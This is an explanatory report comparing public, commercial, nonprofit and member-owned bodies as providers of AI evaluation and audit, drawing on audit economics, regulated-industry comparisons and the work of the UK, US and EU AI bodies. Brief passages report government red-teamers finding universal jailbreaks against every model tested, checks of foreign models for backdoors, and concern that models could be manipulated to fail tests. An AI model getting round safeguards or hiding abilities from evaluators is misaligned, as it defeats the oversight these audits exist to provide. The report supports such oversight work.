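# Who should provide AI evaluation and audit: public, commercial, nonprofit and member-owned bodies

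## What work has to be done, and who could do it?

AI evaluation and AI audit are the main ways of finding out whether an AI system, and the company that developed it, are as safe as the company claims. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before release. Government institutes, consulting firms, charities and universities test them too, mostly on terms the developer sets. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House document in which they voluntarily promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some American states have gone further. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists four that passed laws on outside verification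 during 2026. Illinois will require yearly third-party audits of large developers from 2028. California will let organisations earn a state designation as "independent verification organisations", but will not require developers to hire one.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. An evaluator might put several hundred virology questions to a model and count the right answers, or see whether the model can break into a practice computer network. An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria and ends in a judgement that other people can rely on. An evaluator can report a score without judging whether it is good enough, but an auditor has to make that judgement or say that there is too little evidence to make it.

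Writers use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" to mean different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any measurement of a model or its maker as evaluation, and keeps "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit, as it uses the term, combines the two and relies on deep access to non-public information. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" for nearly everything, including exploratory tests and monitoring.

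The distinction matters because a test result proves less than people tend to assume. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the science as too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Two years later, the evaluators who spoke to NPR were hardly more confident. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting.

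### The jobs inside an audit

The single word "audit" covers at least five jobs:

1. Writing the tests and standards, which means deciding what counts as harm, what to ask and what score should cause worry.
2. Collecting the evidence by running tests, reading company documents and interviewing staff.
3. Judging the evidence and writing the report.
4. Checking the auditors, both before they start (are they competent?) and afterwards (was the work sound?).
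5. Keeping the shared tests, tools and facilities that all evaluators need.

Even a plain benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, involves several jobs, which Stein and colleagues describe. Someone chooses or writes the questions, which takes knowledge of the model and of the subject being tested, such as biological weapons. Someone connects the questions to the model and runs the test, which can take a good deal of engineering. Someone then reads the scores, decides whether they call for further tests or corrective measures, and writes the report. Stein and colleagues treat the question of who audits the auditor separately. They match jobs to providers by how dangerous and how secret the work is.

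Someone has to maintain the shared resources that evaluations depend on, and this work is easy to overlook. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call these resources evaluation infrastructure: computing power, access to the models, test sets, software for running and scoring tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of it available. The paper's main example is a joint test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that an international network of government institutes ran in July 2025. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but the published record shows no sign that it ran a model. The lead institute had built the tools that scored Kenya's tasks, and automated scoring was least reliable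 in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the documents cannot show whether the division of labour caused the scoring failures or whether Kenya chose its role. But the case shows that different institutes can write the test questions, set the scoring rules and run the tests in a single exercise.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work further, with separate bodies to certify individual evaluators, check that test methods measure what they are supposed to, settle disputes over access, and collect and pay out the money. They reason that the people who write the rules should not also apply them, and that those who apply them should be overseen by someone else. They say that many of these bodies do not exist yet, or exist without a mandate for the task.

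### Governance, security and model audits

Audits also differ in what they examine. Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A governance audit examines how the company runs itself, including how it identifies and rates risks, who is responsible for what, and what happens in an emergency. Most of the evidence is documents. A security audit checks whether an intruder could gain access to the model or the company's data, and it covers buildings as well as computers. A model audit examines the AI system.

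Model audits vary widely in how much work they take. The lightest use automated question sets. The AI Security Institute also gives models multi-step tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. It brings in specialists to probe a model by hand (red teaming) and runs "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. It planned its work in tiers, so that a worrying result in a light test would trigger a more intensive one. A light automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while for the most intensive tests the testing alone can take several weeks.

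Researchers who agree that testing a model in isolation is not enough still disagree about what else an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is only used inside the company, and because a sound model is still a risk in a careless organisation. They found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors focused on models and paid comparatively little attention to how companies managed risk. Kalkar and colleagues put more emphasis on how each firm uses a model. They point out that one firm may use a model to screen job applicants while another uses the same model to draft emails, and that perhaps only the screening needs outside verification.

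### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An examiner's level of access to a model limits what the examiner can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out the usual terms for levels of access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) catalogues in detail what each level includes.

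| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs. The developer may add a version without safety training, or show the model's written reasoning |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data |
| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal activity in full, and retrain it towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing |

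If a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus, an evaluator who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can train the model not to refuse, then repeat the question. With white-box access, the evaluator can also search the model's internal activity for traces of the knowledge.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's design, and notes on how to defeat a safeguard are dangerous if they leak. Charnock and colleagues think security measures can probably contain these risks, such as an interface that allows deep tests while the model stays on the developer's servers.

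*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and the same test still works after the developer redesigns the model. The paper also notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so even "full" access to a model doesn't give an auditor all the facts about it. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information as a separate matter, covering training data, the results of in-house tests and details of safeguards.

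What evaluators can learn depends on how much time they have as well as the type of access. White-box access for four days could easily reveal less than black-box access for a month. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR.

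### The providers

Four types of organisation supply this work from outside the developer.

A public body is a government agency or institute, funded by and answerable to the state, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. A commercial auditor is a for-profit firm that sells evaluation or audit work. The consulting firm Accenture began doing this for Anthropic in September 2026, with evaluators who work inside the company. A nonprofit evaluator, such as the prominent METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has no owners entitled to its profits and is funded by grants, donations or fees. A member-owned body answers to a defined group of members, who might be developers, buyers, insurers or auditors. The closest example in AI is probably the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes reports on safety and security. *A five-step roadmap to closing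 the AI evaluation gap* describes it as a collective effort that several major developers launched.

A body such as a trade association can be both nonprofit and member-owned, because "nonprofit" describes what happens to its money and "member-owned" describes who controls it. Where members hold the votes, their control is more informative than the body's nonprofit status.

Academic groups also do a good deal of evaluation. Adan and colleagues describe SAfriSenti, a South African university project that relied on volunteer annotators, had no outside funding, and ran its benchmark on the university's hardware and some rented computing. Developers' own teams test every major model. They have better access than any outsider, but also an obvious interest in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems, which fits none of the usual categories.

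### Five questions about a provider

Whether a provider is a charity or a company shows only who owns it. How far to trust its findings also depends on who pays it, who selects it, who grants it access, and who may publish what it finds. Stein and colleagues sort auditors largely by selection and payment, and separate those whom a developer picks from those whom a public authority appoints. A provider can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies but relies on them for unreleased models and free computing.

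Take two invented nonprofits, the Ames Institute and the Boyle Institute.

| Question | Ames | Boyle |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Nobody; it is a nonprofit | Nobody; it is a nonprofit |
| Who pays it? | The developer, project by project | A fund to which all developers must contribute |
| Who selects it? | The developer | A regulator, by rotation |
| Who grants access? | The developer, which can withdraw it | The law |
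| Who may publish? | Ames, if the developer approves the text | Boyle, after it removes trade secrets |

A for-profit firm working on Boyle's terms would resemble Boyle more than Ames does. The typical arrangement today is closer to the Ames column. Kalkar and colleagues find that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Some of this is negotiable, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluator and developer agree on access, information handling, independence and legal protection before a review begins.

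An evaluator's independence can change over time. It may be free to publish whatever it likes this year but have no computing credits next year, which is why Adan and colleagues count the ability to repeat tests and continue testing as part of independence.

### One model, from training to release

An invented model called Tern shows when each job comes up.

The work starts before Tern exists, when a standards body writes down what would count as dangerous help with a pathogen. A separate institute maintains a held-out test, which is a set of questions on the subject kept secret so that no developer can train a model on the answers. It also maintains the software for running the test. Inspect, which the AI Security Institute built and gives away, is a real example of such software. These are the jobs of writing tests and maintaining shared tools.

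During the months of training, the developer's own team already collects evidence by running benchmarks on saved copies of the unfinished model. Partway through, Tern overtakes the best existing model on general tests, which is one of the points at which the AI Security Institute suggests examining a model more closely. A security auditor visits in the same month, because an unfinished model is also worth stealing.

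Four weeks before the planned release, an outside evaluator gets access. The automated tests take a few days, and Tern scores higher on biology than any earlier model. That result triggers red teaming by biologists, who need a version of Tern that does not refuse. After the red teaming, the evaluator judges the results against the written standard and reports that Tern has crossed the threshold, and that its safeguards held in all but two of the attacks. A governance auditor checks what the developer's published policy requires at that threshold and whether the company did it. The developer fixes the two gaps, and the evaluator retests them.

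The developer or, where the law says so, a regulator then decides whether to release Tern. Kalkar and colleagues insist that an evaluator's findings are evidence for a decision that somebody else makes. In practice, developers also keep adjusting a model until the last moment, so the version of Tern that goes on sale may differ from the one the evaluator saw.

Two months after release, the developer lets Tern browse the web. The earlier finding covered Tern without browsing, so it no longer holds, and collection and judging start again for the new version. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically in such cases, because they can become misleading within days or weeks. Last, an oversight body checks the auditors. It picks the Tern evaluation at random from the year's files, reads the evaluator's working papers, and either accepts the work, accepts it with corrections, or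 finds it deficient and orders the evaluator to redo the analysis at its own expense.

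## Which features of an audit decide who should carry it out?

An oversight body can send back a bad evaluation only if it can tell the evaluation was bad. Governments face a similar difficulty when they decide whether to run a prison or a school themselves or pay a company to run it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that the choice depends largely on how much of the job a contract can describe.

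### What a contract leaves out

Whether a government uses an employee or a contractor matters mainly because contracts have gaps. If a government could write down everything it wanted, either could sign the same terms. When a situation comes up that the contract does not mention, a contractor who controls the facility can decide alone what to do, while a public employee has to ask permission.

In Hart and colleagues' economic model, a single manager can put effort into cutting costs, which makes the service somewhat worse, or into improving the service. If the manager is a contractor, he keeps everything he saves and bears none of the damage to quality, so he cuts too much. To be paid for an improvement, he has to bargain with the government, and they split the gain equally, so he puts less effort into improvements than would be ideal. If the manager is an employee, she gets only a share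 of the gain from a cost cut or an improvement, and the government can replace her and keep part of the value, so she has little reason to pursue either.

Suppose a government pays a fixed sum to have AI models tested for dangerous knowledge of biology (the figures here are invented). The manager running the tests could replace expert probing with automated question sets. The change would take £50,000 worth of her time and save £100,000, but the public would lose information worth £80,000. If she is a contractor, she keeps the saving, so she makes the change and is £50,000 better off, though everyone together is £30,000 worse off. If she is an employee, she would get at most half of the £20,000 that remains after subtracting the damage from the saving. That is less than her time is worth, so she doesn't make the change.

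The manager might also be able to develop a better way of testing, which would be worth £120,000 and again take £50,000 of her time. As a contractor, she could bargain for half the value, £60,000, so she would develop it. If she were an employee, the government could use part of the idea without her. If it could get half the value that way, she could bargain for only £30,000 and would not develop the idea. Hiring a contractor rather than an employee therefore leaves everyone together £40,000 better off if both ideas are available, but £30,000 worse off if only the cost cut is.

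In the full model the contractor is always cheaper, but quality can be higher or lower. Public provision does better when the damage from cost cuts is almost as large as the savings, provided that improvements matter little or public employees have as much reason to make them as contractors do. Hart and colleagues think that private companies are suited to collecting rubbish but not to running maximum-security prisons. They describe an immigration detention centre in New Jersey whose operator, ESMOR, was able under its contract to hire former warehouse guards. During a riot in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

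A contract for an AI test can specify the number of questions, the days of testing and the format of the report. It is much more difficult to specify how hard the testers must try to get the model to show what it can do. One team might rephrase a request fifty ways, give the model tools, or break a task into steps, while another might ask twice and stop. Both could report that the model failed the task. Hart and colleagues assume that a government can see poor quality but cannot prove it to a court, whereas a government that buys AI tests may not see the poor quality at all.

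Their discussion of weapons and foreign policy helps separate tests that are easy to specify in a contract from those that are hard to specify. A government can buy a weapon from a private company because it can set exact performance targets. It cannot list in advance everything its diplomats will have to do, and a private foreign ministry could charge extra each time the government changed its mind. A plain benchmark is fairly similar to the weapon, while an open-ended search for dangerous abilities in a new model is more like diplomacy, because nobody knows beforehand what the testers will need to try.

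Competition can solve the problem if customers can judge what they are getting and go elsewhere, so Hart and colleagues are more favourable to private schools than to private hospitals, whose patients often cannot tell whether the hospital has skimped on their care. Buyers of AI evaluations can judge quality no better than those patients can. Today the buyer is usually the developer, which may accept a shallow search.

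Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, tested the theory on ambulances in Stockholm, where private companies worked alongside a public one. Dispatchers chose ambulances mainly by distance, regardless of who owned them, so the researchers could compare private and public crews on calls from the same residential block. Private crews responded 8 per cent faster and reached the patient 7 per cent faster. The contracts covered these times, but no fine depended on whether patients survived. Patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4 per cent more likely to die within three years, a rise of about 0.4 percentage points from 31 per cent. Private crews also left about a third more patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute the worse outcomes to the private companies' savings on staff, which included longer hours, more temporary workers and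 less training.

Private providers do not always do worse. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite research in which private Swedish nursing homes had lower death rates than public ones. They suggest that private provision may work better for nursing homes than for ambulances because people can choose a nursing home but not an ambulance. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm do not choose its evaluator either, so ambulances are probably the better comparison. Stricter contracts might still help. The *Procure Better* project at IFN, the Swedish research institute where Tyrefors works, is studying whether tougher requirements in later ambulance tenders fixed the problem.

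### Nine regulated industries

Hart and colleagues explain why a contract might fail, but a regulator also has to consider secrecy, scarce skills and the number of companies to examine. Stein and colleagues looked at how eight American audit regimes and one European regime handle these issues. They chose sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and that innovate quickly.

They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven "demand-side factors", which are features of the risk and of the audit rather than of the auditor. They converted these ratings to 1, 2 or 3 and averaged them. Separately, they ranked the regimes by how far a public body writes the audit rules, collects the evidence and judges it.

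| Regime | Average score | What the public body does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three steps |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three steps |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three steps |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three, with much evidence from outside parties |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 | Writes standards; outside auditors do much of the rest |
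| Ratings of financial securities | 1.50 | Writes standards |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | Writes standards |
| Companies' annual reports | 1.43 | Writes standards |

Public bodies do more where the scores are higher. Stein and colleagues attribute this mainly to what they call criticality, which combines four of the factors: how badly outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. Market concentration also matters, because a regulator can inspect a few nuclear plants itself but cannot test every model of radio.

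The nuclear case shows how the ratings work.

| Factor | How Stein and colleagues measured it | Nuclear cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the risk | Length of international standards, and share still in draft | Medium: over 2,000 pages, under half in draft |
| Harm to outsiders | Britain's National Risk Register | High: "catastrophic" |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years | High: 43 million |
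| Market concentration | An index that rises as fewer firms hold more of the market | High: 1,500 |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium: inspections and simulations |
| Sensitivity of information | Strictest government classification | High: "restricted" |
| Rarity of skills | Salary for a comparable job | Medium: $122,000 |

Nuclear cybersecurity has four high ratings and three medium ones, which average 2.57. The published figure of 2.66 leaves out one of the mediums, but nuclear cybersecurity ranks first either way. Stein and colleagues argue that the harm and secrecy involved call for an independent auditor. They add that a government agency's slow hiring does little damage because the market is concentrated, and that the agency can get the money to build expertise because the public cares about nuclear safety. In practice, everyone involved helps write the audit.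 The American regulator collects the evidence with the plants' own staff, judges it, and checks the auditors.

### From the features to an auditor

Stein and colleagues describe four types of auditor. A public body is independent of the company and can have legal powers and security clearances, but it is slow to expand. Private auditors appointed by a public body bring specialist skills and must do good work if they want that body to appoint them again, though tendering takes time. Private auditors chosen by the company they examine can expand quickly, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want the company to hire them again. Internal auditors know the product best and can see nearly everything, but they share their employer's interests.

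These types are idealised. Publicly appointed auditors often have conflicts of interest too, for example because they also sell consulting to the companies they examine. The scheme has no separate type for nonprofits or member-owned bodies, so it is little help in judging whether ownership matters once the method of appointment is settled.

The choice among the four then takes three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or its appointee should do it. The company may choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test procedure is standard.
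2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits that need little sensitive information favours private auditors.
3. Pick the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in AI tests that meet three conditions: they concern critical risks, such as those to national security; they need grey-box or white-box access; and they involve sensitive information. Private auditors could do governance audits, simple black-box benchmarks and most security audits (all but those that would reveal dangerous information), while a public body accredits them and penalises bad work.

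A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon involves a severe possible harm, though experts disagree about how likely that harm is. A record of the model's answers could itself be dangerous, and the test may need deep access to the model and a lot of manual work. These features make the test critical. At the second step, a public body may have too few biologists who can also test AI models, but it can appoint outside specialists. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

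The earlier economic theory supports this less firmly. Skimping on the search for dangerous abilities could do great damage, which favours public employees. But the methods are new and need improving, and contractors have more reason to improve them. When both effects are large, the model of Hart and colleagues does not clearly favour either group. Appointed specialists might offer some of the benefits of each, if the public body has the expertise to notice shallow work.

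By the three steps, a private firm could review how a company identifies risks and handles emergencies. Few of the documents involved would endanger the public if they leaked, and auditors in other industries do similar reviews. But a company should choose its own auditor only if the audit procedure is standard, and it is hardly standard yet. Stein and colleagues count 12 requests for AI standards under discussion at JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. An auditor on a fixed fee could also confirm that an emergency plan exists without finding out whether staff have read it. Until standards are firmer, it would be safer for a public body to appoint the private firm.

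### How many people would a public body need?

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing needs in two ways, first by asking 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each task takes. Checking the documents of a company's risk management system took one person one to four weeks. Within one to three years, a month of expert probing of a single model might need 10 to 100 people if the risks proved serious.

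They also counted audit staff at American regulators and scaled the counts to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year. Aviation safety had about 1,800 people in comparable work, which scaled to 600 to 900. Medical devices had about 1,200, which scaled to 100 to 200, and nuclear cybersecurity had only about 40, which scaled to 1,250 to 2,000. Where the regulator mostly oversees private auditors, as with radio devices and annual reports, it had fewer than 30 people before scaling and about the same number after. They conclude from this that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI stays critical and concentrated.

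The estimate of hundreds of staff may be right, but the figures scaled from aviation and nuclear regulation support it only weakly. To get staff per dollar, Stein and colleagues divided the aviation staff by about $63 billion of aircraft revenue. They divided the nuclear staff by an estimated $0.36 billion of US spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, which excludes the plants' electricity sales. Dividing by such a small number would make any regulator look heavily staffed. The specialists' estimates are better evidence because they are based on the work to be done, though the ranges are wide and the specialists stressed their uncertainty.

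The mix of skills a regulator needs depends on whether it carries out audits itself. Regulators that examine complex products themselves employ mostly technical specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of audit teams. An agency that only supervises private auditors can employ more generalists.

### Who should write the tests?

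Stein and colleagues expect almost every type of auditor to help write audits, which leaves open who should write any particular test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, take up that question. They compare four approaches:

- A government institute writes the test alone. It can use classified information and is independent of the developers, but the work is expensive and does little to help other test writers emerge.
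- The institute hires outside experts to write it jointly. This adds skills and keeps secrets under control, at the price of more coordination.
- A public body, foundation or AI company pays an outside group to write the test independently. Several groups can try different methods and repeat each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
- The AI company writes the test itself. It has the expertise and the access, and also an interest in passing.

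The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these, but the text lists eight. Four concern the risk: what subject knowledge the test needs, whether it draws on secret information, how urgent it is, and whether the people writing it want to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the level of model access, the cost, the technical skills, and how easily an outsider can verify that the finished test works.

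Thurnherr and colleagues choose who should write a test in two steps. They first ask who is capable of writing it, which depends on things like expertise, clearance and access. Among those candidates, they then look for the one most likely to produce a good test quickly and with enough independence for the risk at stake. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work, and how long that would take.

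This last question raises the problem of the incomplete contract again. A developer can reasonably write a test if outsiders can run it on several models and check that it distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. But if only the developer can judge whether the test works, the developer's expertise is a poor reason to trust the test.

Different bodies may be suited to writing different tests of the same danger. Thurnherr and colleagues imagine a white-box test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. It might need classified information and extensive access, so they say government institutes should write it in-house. They also imagine a study of whether a model helps novices use information that is already public, which depends more on expertise in biology than on classified information. For this study, they suggest that governments pay several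 outside groups to write tests, and perhaps require AI companies to write some that others can verify. They suggest the same for black-box tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

At the time few groups could write such tests, so much of the paper is about how governments could help more groups do so. It proposes shared software, computing grants, guidance on which tests are wanted, and accreditation. An institute could also negotiate model access for outside groups, so that they depend less on contracts with the developers they test, or it could temporarily take on some of the groups' legal liability. Developers might have to report which tests they have written, or register safety tests before running them.

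Thurnherr and colleagues think most of the direct support should be given over the next two to four years, after which governments could concentrate on supervising the market. One of their reasons is that a government institute can lose its budget. If it is the only body writing serious tests, nobody would be left to write them.

### How far can the method be trusted?

The nine cases make a useful checklist but provide only limited statistical evidence. Stein and colleagues call their cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and they plot the regimes by rank, which hides whether two neighbours are almost identical or far apart.

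Some of the measurements are odd. The search for nuclear cybersecurity found 43 million news results and the one for power-grid cybersecurity 50,000, a difference that probably reflects the search terms more than public concern. The paper rates the market for defence contractors' cybersecurity as highly concentrated based on an index value of 176, although its own threshold for "high" is 1,000. Correcting that rating to "low" would lower the regime's average from 1.86 to 1.57. The top three regimes would stay the same, but the order in the middle is not reliable enough to support much of an argument.

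A bigger problem is that Stein and colleagues' average score for AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how the industry develops and what the audit covers. That range runs from below the score for power-grid cybersecurity to above the score for nuclear, so the scores alone can't show that AI needs nuclear-style oversight. That conclusion depends on a judgement that the risks are severe, and someone who disagrees can follow the same three steps and conclude that private auditors should do the work.

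Stein and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. Drawing on a theory of how public and private organisations share work, they assume that an audit works well when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions. But the pattern of who audits in these regimes is weak evidence about who should carry out an audit, because politics and history also shaped the regimes and some have failed. The paper mentions, for example, the financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal.

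Several assumptions about the AI industry are also out of date. The $25 billion was an estimate of American revenue from generative AI in 2024. By August 2026 OpenAI's revenue alone was running above $40 billion a year worldwide, as The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). The staff estimate should not rise in proportion, because a developer can double its sales without releasing twice as many models, and Stein and colleagues concede that revenue is a poor guide to the demand for audits. They based their assumption of six developers in the market on Europe's regulation of online platforms. They also described internal auditing as close to the norm, but they wrote before American states began passing audit laws and consulting firms began placing evaluators inside developers.

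The number of developers may matter less than how often they change their models. If each substantial change calls for a new evaluation, six companies can produce more work than a small public body can handle. Brundage and colleagues (2026) expect governments to struggle with systems that change so fast and take such specialised knowledge to examine, and they want private auditors to do most of the work. Public authorities would set minimum requirements for independence and competence, supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits. They also think it unwise to give one institution so much power over AI oversight.

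Much of the disagreement is about which question to ask first. Stein and colleagues first ask how dangerous and secret the work is, and then consider capacity. Brundage and colleagues think a government that lacks the capacity can't do the dangerous work well. But they offer financial auditing as the precedent, and it ties for the lowest score among the nine regimes. Power-grid cybersecurity would be a better precedent, because a failure there could be catastrophic and the regulator still leaves most of the auditing to others.

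## What can a government body do that others cannot?

A government can force a company to hand over a product for testing, and it can keep the product off the market. No firm or charity has these powers, even where private firms do most of the auditing, as they do for the American power grid. To use them well, a government also needs skilled staff, money and some protection from political pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office each have only some of these things.

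### The case for public provision

Most evaluators get only the access a developer agrees to give, but the EU can insist on it. Its AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate general-purpose models (those with many uses, such as the models behind chatbots). The Commission can request access to the model and its source code, as the European Commission's *Article 92* explains, and developers that refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that a draft of the detailed rules also listed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. Access to the weights would allow white-box tests, which outsiders can otherwise run only if the developer agrees.

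Some tests also require secret information. To find out whether a model would help a terrorist make a nerve agent, a tester needs to know which steps terrorists usually fail at, and intelligence agencies don't publish that. The AI Security Institute says that working out how an AI system could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Governments can share such information with private evaluators who have security clearance, but they still control access to it.

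A public body does not have to please developers to win contracts, but it must answer questions from elected politicians, which a private evaluator can ignore. In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how many officials were working on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The Commission replied with staff numbers, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

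Finally, a government can act on what it finds. A nonprofit that discovers a dangerous model can warn the developer or the public, if its contract allows, while the European Commission can restrict the model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Besides testing models, it looks for ways to make them safer and advises ministers. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

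The institute has no regulatory powers. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements, and it cannot order them to fix or delay anything.

The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gives the main results in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. On apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, models' success rates rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, an expert-level task that could require up to ten years of experience.

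The institute's staff also attacked the models' safeguards, looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

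These numbers are for 2025 models, but they show that a well-funded public body can run similar tests on competing companies' models year after year and publish the trend. A nonprofit with the same money and access could probably have produced most of these results. The state has a particular advantage in choosing which dangers to test for, because secret information matters there.

In July 2026 the institute published a briefing on how much computing power a cyber test should use. The institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If so, two honest evaluators could reach different findings about the same model because one spent more.

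This is one reason to doubt that any public body can certify AI models yet. In 2024 the institute wrote that the science was too young for certification. It was unsure how closely its testers could measure a model's full capabilities. Users can improve a model in ways that testers do not foresee, for example by connecting it to other software. The institute also worried that someone might manipulate a model to fail particular tests, and that a quick automated test might miss a danger that a slower one would catch. A mistaken government certificate could do more harm than a mistaken private one because it would carry more authority.

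### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

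NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign models for hidden "backdoors". It is also tasked with protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

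The centre has a small budget for all this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's operational budget at $15 million.

Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, as in Britain. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department had also renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These let the government test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, and more money alone might not give it the authority to carry them out, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has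 published very little since June 2026.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies that enforces a law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

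The office can test a model only on two grounds in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Commission may evaluate a model if the developer's information is not enough to show whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate a risk on a European scale, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

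The office told Müller that it had more than 140 staff, but many do other work. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units that deal with compliance and with the dangers of the most advanced models employed 71 people in August 2026, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. The office started with €46.5 million, less than half of the British institute's initial funding.

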